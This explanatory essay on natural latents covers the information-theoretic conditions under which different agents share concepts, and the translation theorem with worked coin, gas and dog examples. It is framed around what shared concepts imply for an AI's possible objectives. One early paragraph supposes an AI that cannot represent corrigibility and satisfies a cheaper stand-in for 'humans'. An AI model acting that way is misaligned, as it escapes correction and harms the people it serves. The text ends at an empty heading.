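# Natural latents: concepts that different agents share, and what they imply about the objectives an AI could have

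## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A natural latent is a hidden variable that captures all and only the information that several parts of the world share. Temperature is the standard example. Once the gas in a sealed tank has settled, measuring any sizeable pocket of it reveals the temperature of the whole. For someone who knows the temperature, the motion of molecules in one pocket reveals nothing more about the motion in a distant one. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend), proved in *Natural Latents* (2025) that an agent's model of the world must include such a variable if it predicts the parts correctly and fully explains how they relate. Some alignment theorists go much further and conclude from results of this kind that the objectives an AI could have are far fewer than they seem.

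### An objective could be almost anything

An agent's objective is whatever its choices aim at. Theorists write it as a function that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. There are a great many such functions, even for a very simple world. Suppose the world consists of ten coins on a table, which can lie in 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails. There are 2^1,024 ways to sort these arrangements into good and bad, a number with 309 digits, and each way is a possible objective. The real world has far more possible arrangements, so it allows far more objectives. Even with only ten coins, an observer who thinks all of these objectives equally likely can learn how the agent rates 1,023 of the arrangements and still have only a 50% chance of guessing the last one.

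The best-known statement of this openness is in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that an artificial mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Somebody deciding whether to switch on a particular system also needs to know how likely different goals are, which the thesis does not address. Watching the system does not help much by itself either, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, which is an objective of the numerical kind just described. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts this point. For example, the behaviour of a creature that only twitches maximises a function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches.

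Concepts can reduce the number of possible objectives. Suppose the agent at the table thinks about the coins only through the number of heads. That number takes eleven values, so 2^11 = 2,048 good-or-bad objectives remain. Learning the agent's objective also becomes possible, because an observer who sees how the agent rates one arrangement with five heads knows how it rates the other 251. Wentworth made the same point about human values in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that people care about trousers, windows and trees, and very little about fluctuations in quantum fields, so anyone trying to learn what people value need not consider "all possible value functions over quantum fields".

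The extension from human values to the objectives of an AI takes three claims:

1. Different agents in the same environment share many concepts.
2. An agent can want only what it has a concept of.
3. Likely objectives therefore draw on a limited, shared stock of concepts.

The third claim doesn't follow directly from the earlier ones, because an AI could share every human concept and still want something that only its other concepts can express. The word "likely" in the claim allows for this possibility, but that likelihood needs its own argument. Sharing concepts also wouldn't mean sharing objectives. Humans and a powerful machine could agree on what a paperclip is, but that agreement wouldn't make the machine any safer if it wanted only paperclips. If the argument works, it gives a prior over objectives, meaning a probability for each candidate objective, set before anyone looks at how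 developers trained the system or how it behaves.

The first claim matters even to people who doubt the rest. Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk. It considers what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's internal language. Nobody could then align the system fully with human values, or even get it to follow instructions robustly, because it could not represent what the words mean. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, would also fail unless that concept happened to be natural enough to translate. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might prefer something that fits that version equally well but takes fewer resources to maintain.

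### Observables, latents and world models

Someone wakes up and sees that the street is wet, and a friend across town says on the phone that there are puddles there. The wet street and the puddles are observables, parts of the world that an agent can in principle measure, and they are represented mathematically as random variables. Neither person saw any rain. "Rain last night" is a latent variable, or latent, which is a variable in an agent's model that the agent infers from observables and does not measure directly.

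An agent's world model is the part that predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will lead to. Here it predicts a soggy lawn, and wet socks for anyone who crosses the lawn in sandals. The agent's ontology is the set of concepts that make up its world model, such as rain, lawn and sandals. If the objective is to keep feet dry, it scores outcomes only by whether feet are dry, which the world model has to represent.

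A latent can compress a great deal of information. In the interview, Wentworth gave the example of the water bottle beside him. It contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10^23), but most reasoning about it needs only six numbers for its position and orientation and a few more for the lid.

*Natural Latents: The Math*, the December 2023 post that defined natural latents, makes the notion of a latent precise enough for proofs. It treats a latent Λ over observables X as a conditional distribution P[Λ | X], a rule that gives the probability of each value of Λ for every way the observables could turn out. Agents who predict well will agree on the frequencies of the observables, P[X], because these are facts about the world, but they can differ in the rule they add. One person's model of a series of die rolls may contain the die's bias, and another's may contain the bias together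 with the result of an unrelated coin flip.

Everyday concepts are probably not single latents of this simple sort. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell expect words such as "car" and "tree" to need structures made of several latents, and describe the natural latent as a low-level tool for building those structures. When theorists prove things about latents but speak of "concepts", they are relying on work that was still under way.

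### Measuring information in bits

The theorems use four ideas from information theory, and coins are enough to explain them.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a variable X is. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a lower entropy, about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

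Conditional entropy, written H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a clerk writes down the result of a fair coin flip but makes a mistake one time in ten. A stranger has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin before reading the note and 0.47 bits after. If the clerk never made mistakes, the remaining uncertainty would be zero, and the coin's result would be a function of the note.

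Mutual information is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). The careless clerk's note therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries the same 0.53 bits about the note.

A second clerk can illustrate conditional independence. This clerk watches the same flip and makes mistakes as often as the first, but independently. The two notes agree 82 percent of the time, and each provides about 0.32 bits of information about the other. But somebody who saw the coin land can't guess the second note any better after reading the first. If the coin fell heads, each clerk writes "heads" with probability 0.9, and both do so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The notes are independent given the flip, so their mutual information given the flip is zero.

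These ideas give the two conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's definition. A latent Λ satisfies mediation over observables X₁ and X₂ if the observables are independent once Λ is known:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

Λ satisfies redundancy if either observable alone is enough to work it out. This means that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or, in the approximate version, both below some small number ε. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. With the careless clerks, the coin flip mediates between the notes exactly but misses redundancy by 0.47 bits, so it is a poor candidate for a natural latent. With clerks who make a mistake once in a thousand flips, the shortfall drops to about 0.011 bits, and the flip is a natural latent over the two notes to a good approximation.

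Many sets of observables have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip gives far too little information to estimate it. Two long runs of flips do have a natural latent, because either run is enough to estimate the bias fairly well.

### Same predictions, different insides

Agents who agree about everything they can observe may still have quite different models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, two characters who recur throughout the literature. Both predict a long series of numbers, and whenever they try to bet against each other, they offer the same odds. Alice's model contains a biased die, while Bob's is a large, messy neural network. Their shared odds do not guarantee that anything in Bob's network corresponds to Alice's die.

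Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, especially his 1975 paper on empirically equivalent systems of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from physics, which it takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction, so no experiment could distinguish the two.

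The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that Quine thought some versions of the doctrine were trivial. For example, changing the spelling of one theoretical term throughout a theory yields a "different" theory with the same consequences. The substantive version says that a complete theory of the world has rivals that predict the same observations but can't be converted into it by reinterpreting terms. Quine wrote of that version, "This, for me, is an open question."

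He was surer of a related point about translation. A linguist who hears a foreign sentence when a rabbit is present can translate it as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts", and can adjust the rest of the translation so that every sentence keeps its overall import. In the mathematics of latents, two latents are equivalent when each is a function of the other. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa, so the mathematics doesn't determine which translation is correct. This may be good enough for the argument about objectives, because an objective that gives high scores to outcomes with rabbits gives the same scores under either description.

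A bigger problem for the argument is that a model's internals could correspond to nothing in any other agent's. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a system that could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally, though everything in between would look like noise. Optimal behaviour is therefore not enough to make minds converge. Wentworth guessed that they converge because evolution and training also favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or to the system's internal settings. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a loosely similar reply to the philosophical version of the problem in 1991. They argued that two theories with identical consequences can still differ in how well the evidence supports them, for instance because only one of them follows from a broader theory that has other successes.

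### From abstraction to natural latents

Wentworth began by asking why high-level descriptions are useful. In the early 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he answered that a good summary of a thing keeps whatever matters to things far away and discards the rest. A driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose streets in Los Angeles without knowing the exact route through the Bay Area, as long as they know the highway and the rough time of arrival. A person who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor.

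By the time of the AXRP interview in May 2022, this had grown into the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds in the same environment come to use mostly the same concepts. Wentworth stated it in three parts: many kinds of agent converge on a broad class of abstractions in the physical world; these are mostly the abstractions humans use; and they come mostly from information that remains relevant at a distance. For the last part he had the telephone theorem, which says that only perfectly conserved information stays relevant over very long distances. He said he had no theorem about which agents would converge.

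In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the main outside review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They distinguished the hypothesis that minds use similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They also wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticised the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and methods.

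*Natural Latents: The Math* came out that December. Its main advance was to allow for approximation, since real gases and real coins satisfy the conditions only roughly. Its definition also admits stochastic natural latents, which may contain some randomness of their own. The September 2025 paper works with the stricter, deterministic kind, where the latent is (nearly) a function of each observable, and presents the results as an answer to the question of when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of another agent's. The field remains tiny, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research.

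### What could count as evidence

Theorems give conditions under which agents are guaranteed to share concepts, but they do not show how often real minds and environments come close to meeting those conditions. Evidence on whether people share concepts comes from language, culture and the brain. Wentworth's favorite example is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two apples, even though the number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples is beyond astronomical. Evidence on machines comes from comparing trained neural networks with each other and with people.

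None of this bears on the claim that an agent can want only what it has a concept of. That claim rests mainly on philosophical argument and on how engineers build learning agents. The conclusion about likely objectives is weakened by any weakness in either premise, and it also requires a method for using an agent's concepts to estimate how probable different objectives are. Training experiments test this conclusion most directly, because researchers can choose which concepts a system has, reward it, and then see what it pursues.

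## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Alice and Bob's odds match, but Bob's network may still contain nothing that corresponds to Alice's die. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that something in Bob's network corresponds to it, without looking inside his model. Conversely, they proved that if her latent explains how the observables relate but is not natural, Bob could be using a latent from which nobody could recover hers.

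### Two agents with the same predictions

The theorem concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about the agents' models:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same distribution P[X₁, X₂].
- Mediation: in Alice's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ, and in Bob's model they are independent given Λᴮ.

The agents need to agree only about these two parts of the world, but they must pick out the same two parts, so that Alice's X₁ is also Bob's X₁. Their predictions about these parts must also match exactly, because the guarantee can fail if they differ even slightly.

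Modellers normally aim for mediation. If two thermometers in a room rise and fall together, a good model contains something that accounts for all of the correlation between them. The mediation assumption applies to each agent's own model, so Bob's latent only has to make the observables independent under Bob's model.

Alice wants Λᴬ to be a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent Bob uses. This means she wants the conditional entropy H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) to be zero bits or close to it.

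*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less formal post by Wentworth and Lorell, illustrates the conditions with an example. An artist covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines, copies only the green lines onto a second sheet, and sends that second sheet to a friend, who adds random purple lines. The two finished pictures are the observables, and the green lines are a natural latent because they meet both conditions. They mediate between the pictures, since the artist's purple lines are independent of the friend's, and they are redundant, since anyone can read them off either picture.

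Other latents over the same pictures satisfy only one of the two conditions. The whole first picture mediates, since someone who has seen it knows all the green lines. But it isn't redundant, because the second picture doesn't show the first artist's purple lines. The number of green lines is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it leaves out where the lines are. In general, a mediator must include everything the observables share and may include more, while a redundant variable can include only what they share and may omit some of it.

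### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent, Λ′, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. For instance, the whole first picture determines the number of green lines.

In their 2023 post on the mathematics, Wentworth and Lorell suggest thinking of the mediator as a pipe between the observables. Information can get from one end to the other only through the pipe, so a fact that is present in full at both ends must have gone through it. Anyone who sees what is in the pipe can therefore learn that fact.

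The 2025 theorem also covers latents that satisfy the conditions only roughly. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observables still carry about each other for someone who knows Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing just one observable. The result is:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

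If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, somebody who knows Λ has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem using only entropy and mutual information. A full argument along these lines takes four steps:

1. Take the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ, and split it into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would survive: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ).
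2. The surviving part is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), because on average extra knowledge never increases uncertainty.
3. The removable part is at most I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ), because X₁ carries at least as much information about Λ′ and X₂ together as about Λ′ alone. This larger quantity equals I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ).
4. The first term in that sum is the mediation error. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X₂ has left.

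Adding the pieces gives the bound. When all three errors are zero, H(Λ′ | Λ) is zero, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell's own proof uses Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They start with a diagram in which Λ points to X₁ and X₂, then attach a copy of Λ′ to each observable. Each copy adds at most ε_red to the diagram's error. In the finished diagram, the two copies are independent given Λ. Since they are copies of the same variable, they can be independent only if Λ determines Λ′.

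Information theorists already knew the inequality. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025), a paper about the mathematics of entropy, lists a slightly sharper version among its well-known tools. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution was to apply it to the concepts of different agents. The mathematics is therefore very well established, and any doubts should be about whether real agents meet the assumptions.

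### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in two ways.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. Any latent that fully explains how the observables relate must contain at least the information in the natural latent, which makes the natural latent the smallest mediator. The natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable. An observer could work out from the natural latent anything they could work out from each observable alone, which makes it the largest redundant variable.

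Wentworth and Lorell illustrate both results with two distant pockets of gas at equilibrium, where the natural latent is the pair of pressure and temperature. This pair plus the result of an unrelated die roll is a larger mediator, and so is the position and velocity of every molecule in one pocket. Both still determine the pressure and temperature. The answer to "is the gas above 50°C?" is a redundant variable with less information than the natural latent, and anyone who knows the temperature can work it out.

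If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are equivalent, like "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts". If the latents are only approximately natural, each still leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

### The translation theorem

If Λᴬ is natural, it is redundant, and Λᴮ mediates by assumption, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ. This gives Alice her guarantee without her having to know anything about Λᴮ except that it mediates.

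The proof of the converse considers two latents that Bob is free to choose. He could use the first observable itself, Λᴮ = X₁. This is a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of this one, so X₁ alone determines Λᴬ. Bob could also choose Λᴮ = X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Λᴬ too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Λᴬ mediates by assumption, so it is natural. In the approximate case, if Λᴬ has at most ε bits of uncertainty given any latent Bob might use, both of its redundancy errors are at most ε.

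The word "any" is essential here. Alice can't count on a stranger sharing a latent that isn't natural, although one particular Bob might happen to share it, as two people trained in the same profession often share odd categories.

Alice's latent must also be assumed to mediate, because guaranteed translation doesn't imply mediation. Suppose her latent is a constant, such as the number 7. Any latent Bob has determines it, because a constant never varies. The constant therefore always translates, even though it explains nothing about how the observables relate. The number of green lines would also translate. A latent is guaranteed to translate if and only if it is redundant. Mediation adds the requirement that the latent capture everything the observables share.

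Wentworth and Lorell suggest uses for the theorem in science and communication. A scientist may want to know whether a concept will survive the next major theory in physics, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. If the current theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the later theory fully explains how those parts interact, any natural latent over them can be expressed in the later theory's terms. Agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and assign words to those latents. They would still have to work out which word goes with which latent, which the theorem doesn't address.

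### A worked example with 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for one simple case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median of the batch, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The observables are the two batches of coin flips. The bias Λ mediates between them exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The majority side in the first batch, Λ′, is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

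Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A rough estimate agrees. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. The chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half is about 6%, and in those cases the majority in the other batch is close to a coin toss, with about 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore about 6% of 1 bit, or 0.06 bits.

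With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the bound ε_med + 2ε_red is about 0.12 bits. Anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound. Λ′ is the majority in the first batch, so the first batch determines it and H(Λ′ | X₁) = 0. Only H(Λ′ | X₂) contributes, and the bound falls to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. This is fairly close to the actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits.

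The majority side is a small redundant variable, but it is far from a natural latent. If you know only that heads won both batches, you can't tell whether it won by ten flips or by five hundred, yet the two margins will be similar.

### Where natural latents exist

An exact natural latent over two observables, X₁ and X₂, exists only if some feature f₁(X₁) equals some feature f₂(X₂) with probability 1. The observables must also be independent given that shared feature.

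Information theorists have studied exactly shared features since the 1970s. Suppose each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ is a dot, and two dots are joined if their values can occur together. A feature that both observables reveal with certainty must be the same for any two joined dots, so the most detailed such feature is which connected group of dots the values belong to. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) states the general result that every pair of variables has a largest common function, and every other common function is a function of it. The largest exactly redundant variable therefore always exists, although it may be a constant. It is a natural latent only if it also mediates between the observables. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), that happens exactly when its entropy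 equals the mutual information between the observables.

A little noise destroys an exact natural latent. The 2026 post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair coin flip and a copy of it, where one time in a hundred a fresh flip replaces the copy. The flip and its copy still have 0.955 bits of mutual information. But every combination of heads and tails can occur, so all the dots are connected and the largest exactly shared variable is a constant. The same would happen to the green lines if the artist sometimes misplaced one at random. Natural latents in the real world are therefore nearly always approximate.

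#### Coins and dice

Three flips of a coin with unknown bias, like two flips, have no good natural latent. The bias is easy to rule out, and Wentworth and Lorell give a further argument that rules out every other candidate. Redundancy requires the first flip alone to determine the latent. A flip has only two outcomes, so the latent is either a constant or equivalent to the first flip. If the bias is uniformly uncertain, as it is for Carol, a constant leaves about 0.21 bits of dependence among the flips unexplained. The first flip does far worse on redundancy, since someone who sees only the second flip has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the first.

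More rolls of a die help if they are grouped into large batches. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 definition had a weaker redundancy condition, which only requires that an observer can recover the latent when any one observable is left out. The bias of a die meets this condition over 1,000 separate rolls, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate. But the error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives a much better bound.

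But the latent can't be too precise. Suppose Carol uses the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips instead of the bias. If she knows the total is 1,000 and the first batch contained 510, she knows the second contained 490. The batches are no longer independent given the latent, so mediation fails badly. Wentworth and Lorell say this causes the subtlest mistakes people make with natural latents.

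*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel to the post on shared variables, identifies a different defect in the exact bias. Someone who has seen one long run of flips still learns about the bias from a second run of the same length. The second run doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which provides half a bit of information however long the runs are. The redundancy error therefore never shrinks to zero, but it becomes a smaller share of the total information a run carries about the bias, which is about 4.4 bits for 1,000 flips and increases with longer runs. The exact bias is a stochastic latent, because no finite number of flips determines it, but Lorell has since proved, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, that a good stochastic natural latent over two observables always comes with a reasonably good deterministic one.

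#### Gases and magnets

In an isolated gas, energy is a natural latent over the state of the gas at two well-separated times. Collisions scramble the details of the molecules' motion, but energy is conserved. If a piston can compress or heat the gas, energy alone is not enough. Distant pockets of the gas are then independent given temperature, pressure and density, and an observer can determine all three from any one pocket. Because the ideal gas law links these quantities, any two of them determine the third.

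Which quantity is a natural latent depends on which parts of the world the agent compares. If two pistons filled with different gases push against each other until they settle, they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so only the pressure is a natural latent between them. If they exchange heat but don't push against each other, the temperature is the natural latent instead.

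The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, is a large grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. Its natural latent changes abruptly as this tendency gets stronger. When the tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, so the natural latent is empty, like the constant that Alice could not use before. When the tendency is strong enough, most of the grid settles into a common direction. That direction is the natural latent, because distant regions are independent given it and any large region reveals it.

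Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in which variables are natural latents, not just in the values those variables take. When a gas freezes, for example, the position and orientation of the resulting solid become natural latents over its pieces. An agent that had learned only the gas's concepts would have to learn new ones.

The observables in these examples have to be far enough apart. Neighbouring magnets influence each other directly, in ways the common direction doesn't explain, so there is no natural latent over the individual magnets. But many different choices of well-separated regions give roughly the same latent.

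#### Dogs

One example isn't enough to learn the general properties of an everyday category. A particular dog may have three legs, for instance. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random sets of dogs as their observables, perhaps a thousand in each. Each set is enough to estimate the general properties of dogs, and given those properties the sets are roughly independent, as long as not too many dogs in one set are close relatives of dogs in another.

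A second natural latent is whether a particular animal is a dog. An observer can tell from its face, fur, bark or genome, and many of these features are roughly independent once the observer knows that it is a dog. On this account, the concept "dog" involves at least two latents, this one and what dogs are like in general.

A reader of the post objected that this is circular, because to gather a thousand dogs, somebody must already know which animals are dogs. Wentworth and Lorell answer that ordinary clustering programs get around the same problem. Such a program starts with a guess about which points belong together, computes the average properties of each group, uses those averages to reassign the points, and repeats until nothing changes. There may be several stable results, but usually only a few, and most of the clusters are the same in each. This answers the circularity objection well,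 but it doesn't fully answer the reader's further point that someone has to choose which properties to cluster on. Wentworth and Lorell expect that sorting animals by genome or by appearance would pick out the same dogs, but people already know that both are relevant to what kind of animal something is.

The same post argues that even human conventions such as laws, which may seem arbitrary, can be natural latents. If people change their laws, the natural latents over police officers and courts will change too. But an alien studying the officers and courts could change the laws only by persuading people to behave differently, not by thinking about the data differently.

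Only the coin example comes with calculated errors. For gases, magnets, dogs and laws, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the conditions should roughly hold. The case is strong for gases, where physics supports both conditions, and much weaker for dogs.

### What else Bob's model may contain

Even when every assumption holds exactly, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's natural latent. It may also contain much more. For example, Bob could use the whole first picture as his latent, with no separate representation of the green lines, and still satisfy the theorem. A function from Bob's latent to Alice's must therefore exist, but computing it might be as hard as breaking a code.

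An agent that tracks every molecule in a room has enough information to calculate the temperature, but it may never have done so. If an agent can have objectives only about things it has concepts of, it is not clear that this one can want the room to be warm. To conclude that agents share concepts in the ordinary sense, theorists need a reason to expect each agent to represent natural latents as separate variables.

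Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons. The first is limited memory. Someone who watches the first artist at work, and will later have to answer questions about the friend's picture without knowing in advance which ones, should remember anything that might be relevant. But she can't remember everything. The smallest summary that keeps all the relevant information is the green lines, so she remembers those and forgets the purple ones. More generally, a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel to predict one thing from another has a reason to use the smallest mediator.

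The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* takes a step towards making this rigorous. It limits a latent's entropy to some number of bits and examines how best to use them. Information that appears in several observables counts several times towards the latent's total mutual information with them, so a latent that maximises this total prioritises what the observables share. The post proves that such a latent is also the best approximate mediator within the limit. This would explain why an agent trying to maximise that total arrives at a mediator, but not why an agent would try to maximise it. For example, an agent that only ever has to report the number of green lines could save memory by forgetting where they are.

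Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that limited memory also doesn't explain the dog example. The general properties of dogs include a typical genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody memorises and most people never see. Yet people organise their thinking around the category as if dogs shared a great many properties that could be looked up if necessary. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open research question why this is useful.

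The second reason is robustness to missing inputs. A driver who can recognise a lorry only by its headlights won't recognise it when they are off. Systems with partial information benefit from relying on variables they can work out from whichever inputs are available, and the natural latent is the largest such variable. Similarly, people who talk to one another have met different dogs but still need to mean roughly the same thing by "dog". This reason fits the dog example better than memory does, because it doesn't require anyone to store the whole latent.

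Neither reason requires an agent to use only natural latents. A machine with plenty of memory could remember the purple lines too, and one that cared about purple lines would. The reader who raised the circularity objection also suggested that usefulness for action may matter more than usefulness for prediction. On this view, an agent would treat a gear as one thing because pushing one tooth turns the whole gear. Prediction and action pick out the same object in this example, but nobody has proved that they generally do.

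Both reasons also apply only where natural latents exist. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post expected natural latents to be common wherever similar observations recur, because any learner that generalises well has to store the repeated information somehow. The reviewer added that, as far as they knew, it was still an open question which properties of environments and agents lead to many of them.

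## How well the theorems hold when their conditions are only roughly met

Real observables almost never have an exact natural latent, so Alice's guarantee is useful only if it still holds approximately when its conditions are roughly met. Small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the guarantee slightly. Differences between the agents' predictions matter far more, and can leave the two agents with completely different natural latents. A latent with randomness of its own can be replaced by a deterministic one, but the known bound on the error this adds is still too loose for many cases.

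### Small errors in mediation and redundancy

With two observables, someone who knows a mediator has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about a redundant variable. The probability that their best guess of the variable is wrong is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. If 0.1 bits remain, the best guess is right at least 95% of the time.

The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, because each copy of the redundant variable in the Bayes-net proof adds its own error. With a copy for each of 1,000 single die rolls, an error of 0.001 bits per copy would add up to 1 bit. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) also contains this proof.

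Single rolls also make poor observables. Suppose every possible bias of a six-sided die is equally likely at the start. One roll then provides only about 0.5 bits of information about the bias, while 500 rolls provide about 15 bits, enough to estimate the chance of each face to within roughly two percentage points. Grouping the rolls into two halves therefore gives better observables and leaves only two copies. Extra observables do no harm if some pair is good enough, because the theorem needs redundancy over only two, so an agent can pick the best pair and ignore the rest.

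However, all these errors are averages, and an average can be tiny even if the loss is occasionally huge. If a million bits are lost once in 10^15 cases, the average loss is a billionth of a bit.

### Predictions that nearly match

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) refutes one version of the claim that agents with nearly the same probabilities have nearly the same natural latents.

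Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two agents' predictions. It is the average number of bits of evidence that data drawn from one agent's distribution provides in favor of that distribution over the other agent's.

Their example is a channel that carries a random message of a million bits, where X₁ is the input and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost sure that the channel works perfectly, but assigns a probability of 2^−50 (about one in 10^15) to it being broken and outputting unrelated noise. Bob is almost sure that it is broken, and assigns the same small probability to it working.

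- Alice can use the message itself, Λᴬ = X₁, as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X₁ determines it exactly. X₂ fails to reveal it only if the channel is broken, so the remaining redundancy error is about 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit.
- Bob can use a constant. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ share under his model, which is also about a billionth of a bit.

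Both latents are very nearly natural, yet Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. With a message of N bits and a probability of 2^−M for the unlikely state of the channel, the errors are about N/2^M, the divergence is about M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. A large enough M makes the errors as small as desired, and the difference between the latents can still be exponentially larger than the divergence. So no general bound of the kind Wentworth and Lorell wanted can exist.

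Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is enough of a disagreement for Alice and Bob to offer each other odds of a quadrillion to one. One reader of the post doubted that natural latents should survive such a disagreement, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another pointed out that abrupt changes are normal near a phase change.

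The example also stops working if the divergence between the agents is much smaller. At M = 10, each latent has an error of nearly 1,000 bits, so neither is natural. For a million-bit message, the divergence has to be well above 20 bits. Agents can easily reach that level over a large body of data, since an average difference of 0.01 bits on each of 5,000 independent observations adds up to 50 bits. But small differences spread over many observations may not resemble a disagreement about one broken channel, and nobody has shown how often the dangerous kind of disagreement occurs.

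#### When one agent predicts much better

The alignment argument has to cover an AI that predicts the world far better than people do, and such an AI's probabilities will not match theirs. A person who believes that star signs shape character has a latent in her model that links birthdays with temperaments, but an AI that knows the two are unrelated doesn't need one. The AI can also have concepts that people lack. For example, an AI that has broken a cipher can find the same text in an encrypted file and the original, which look unrelated to most people.

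People and machines may still agree closely about much of everyday life, such as whether a room is warm. A reader of the 2025 paper pointed out that an approximate theorem would be useful here, because it would show that people's latents must have approximate counterparts in an AI's model wherever the AI predicted only slightly better than people. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had no such theorem for ordinary probabilities. Initial agreement would not be enough either, because the AI could later learn things that people had not.

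#### Possible repairs

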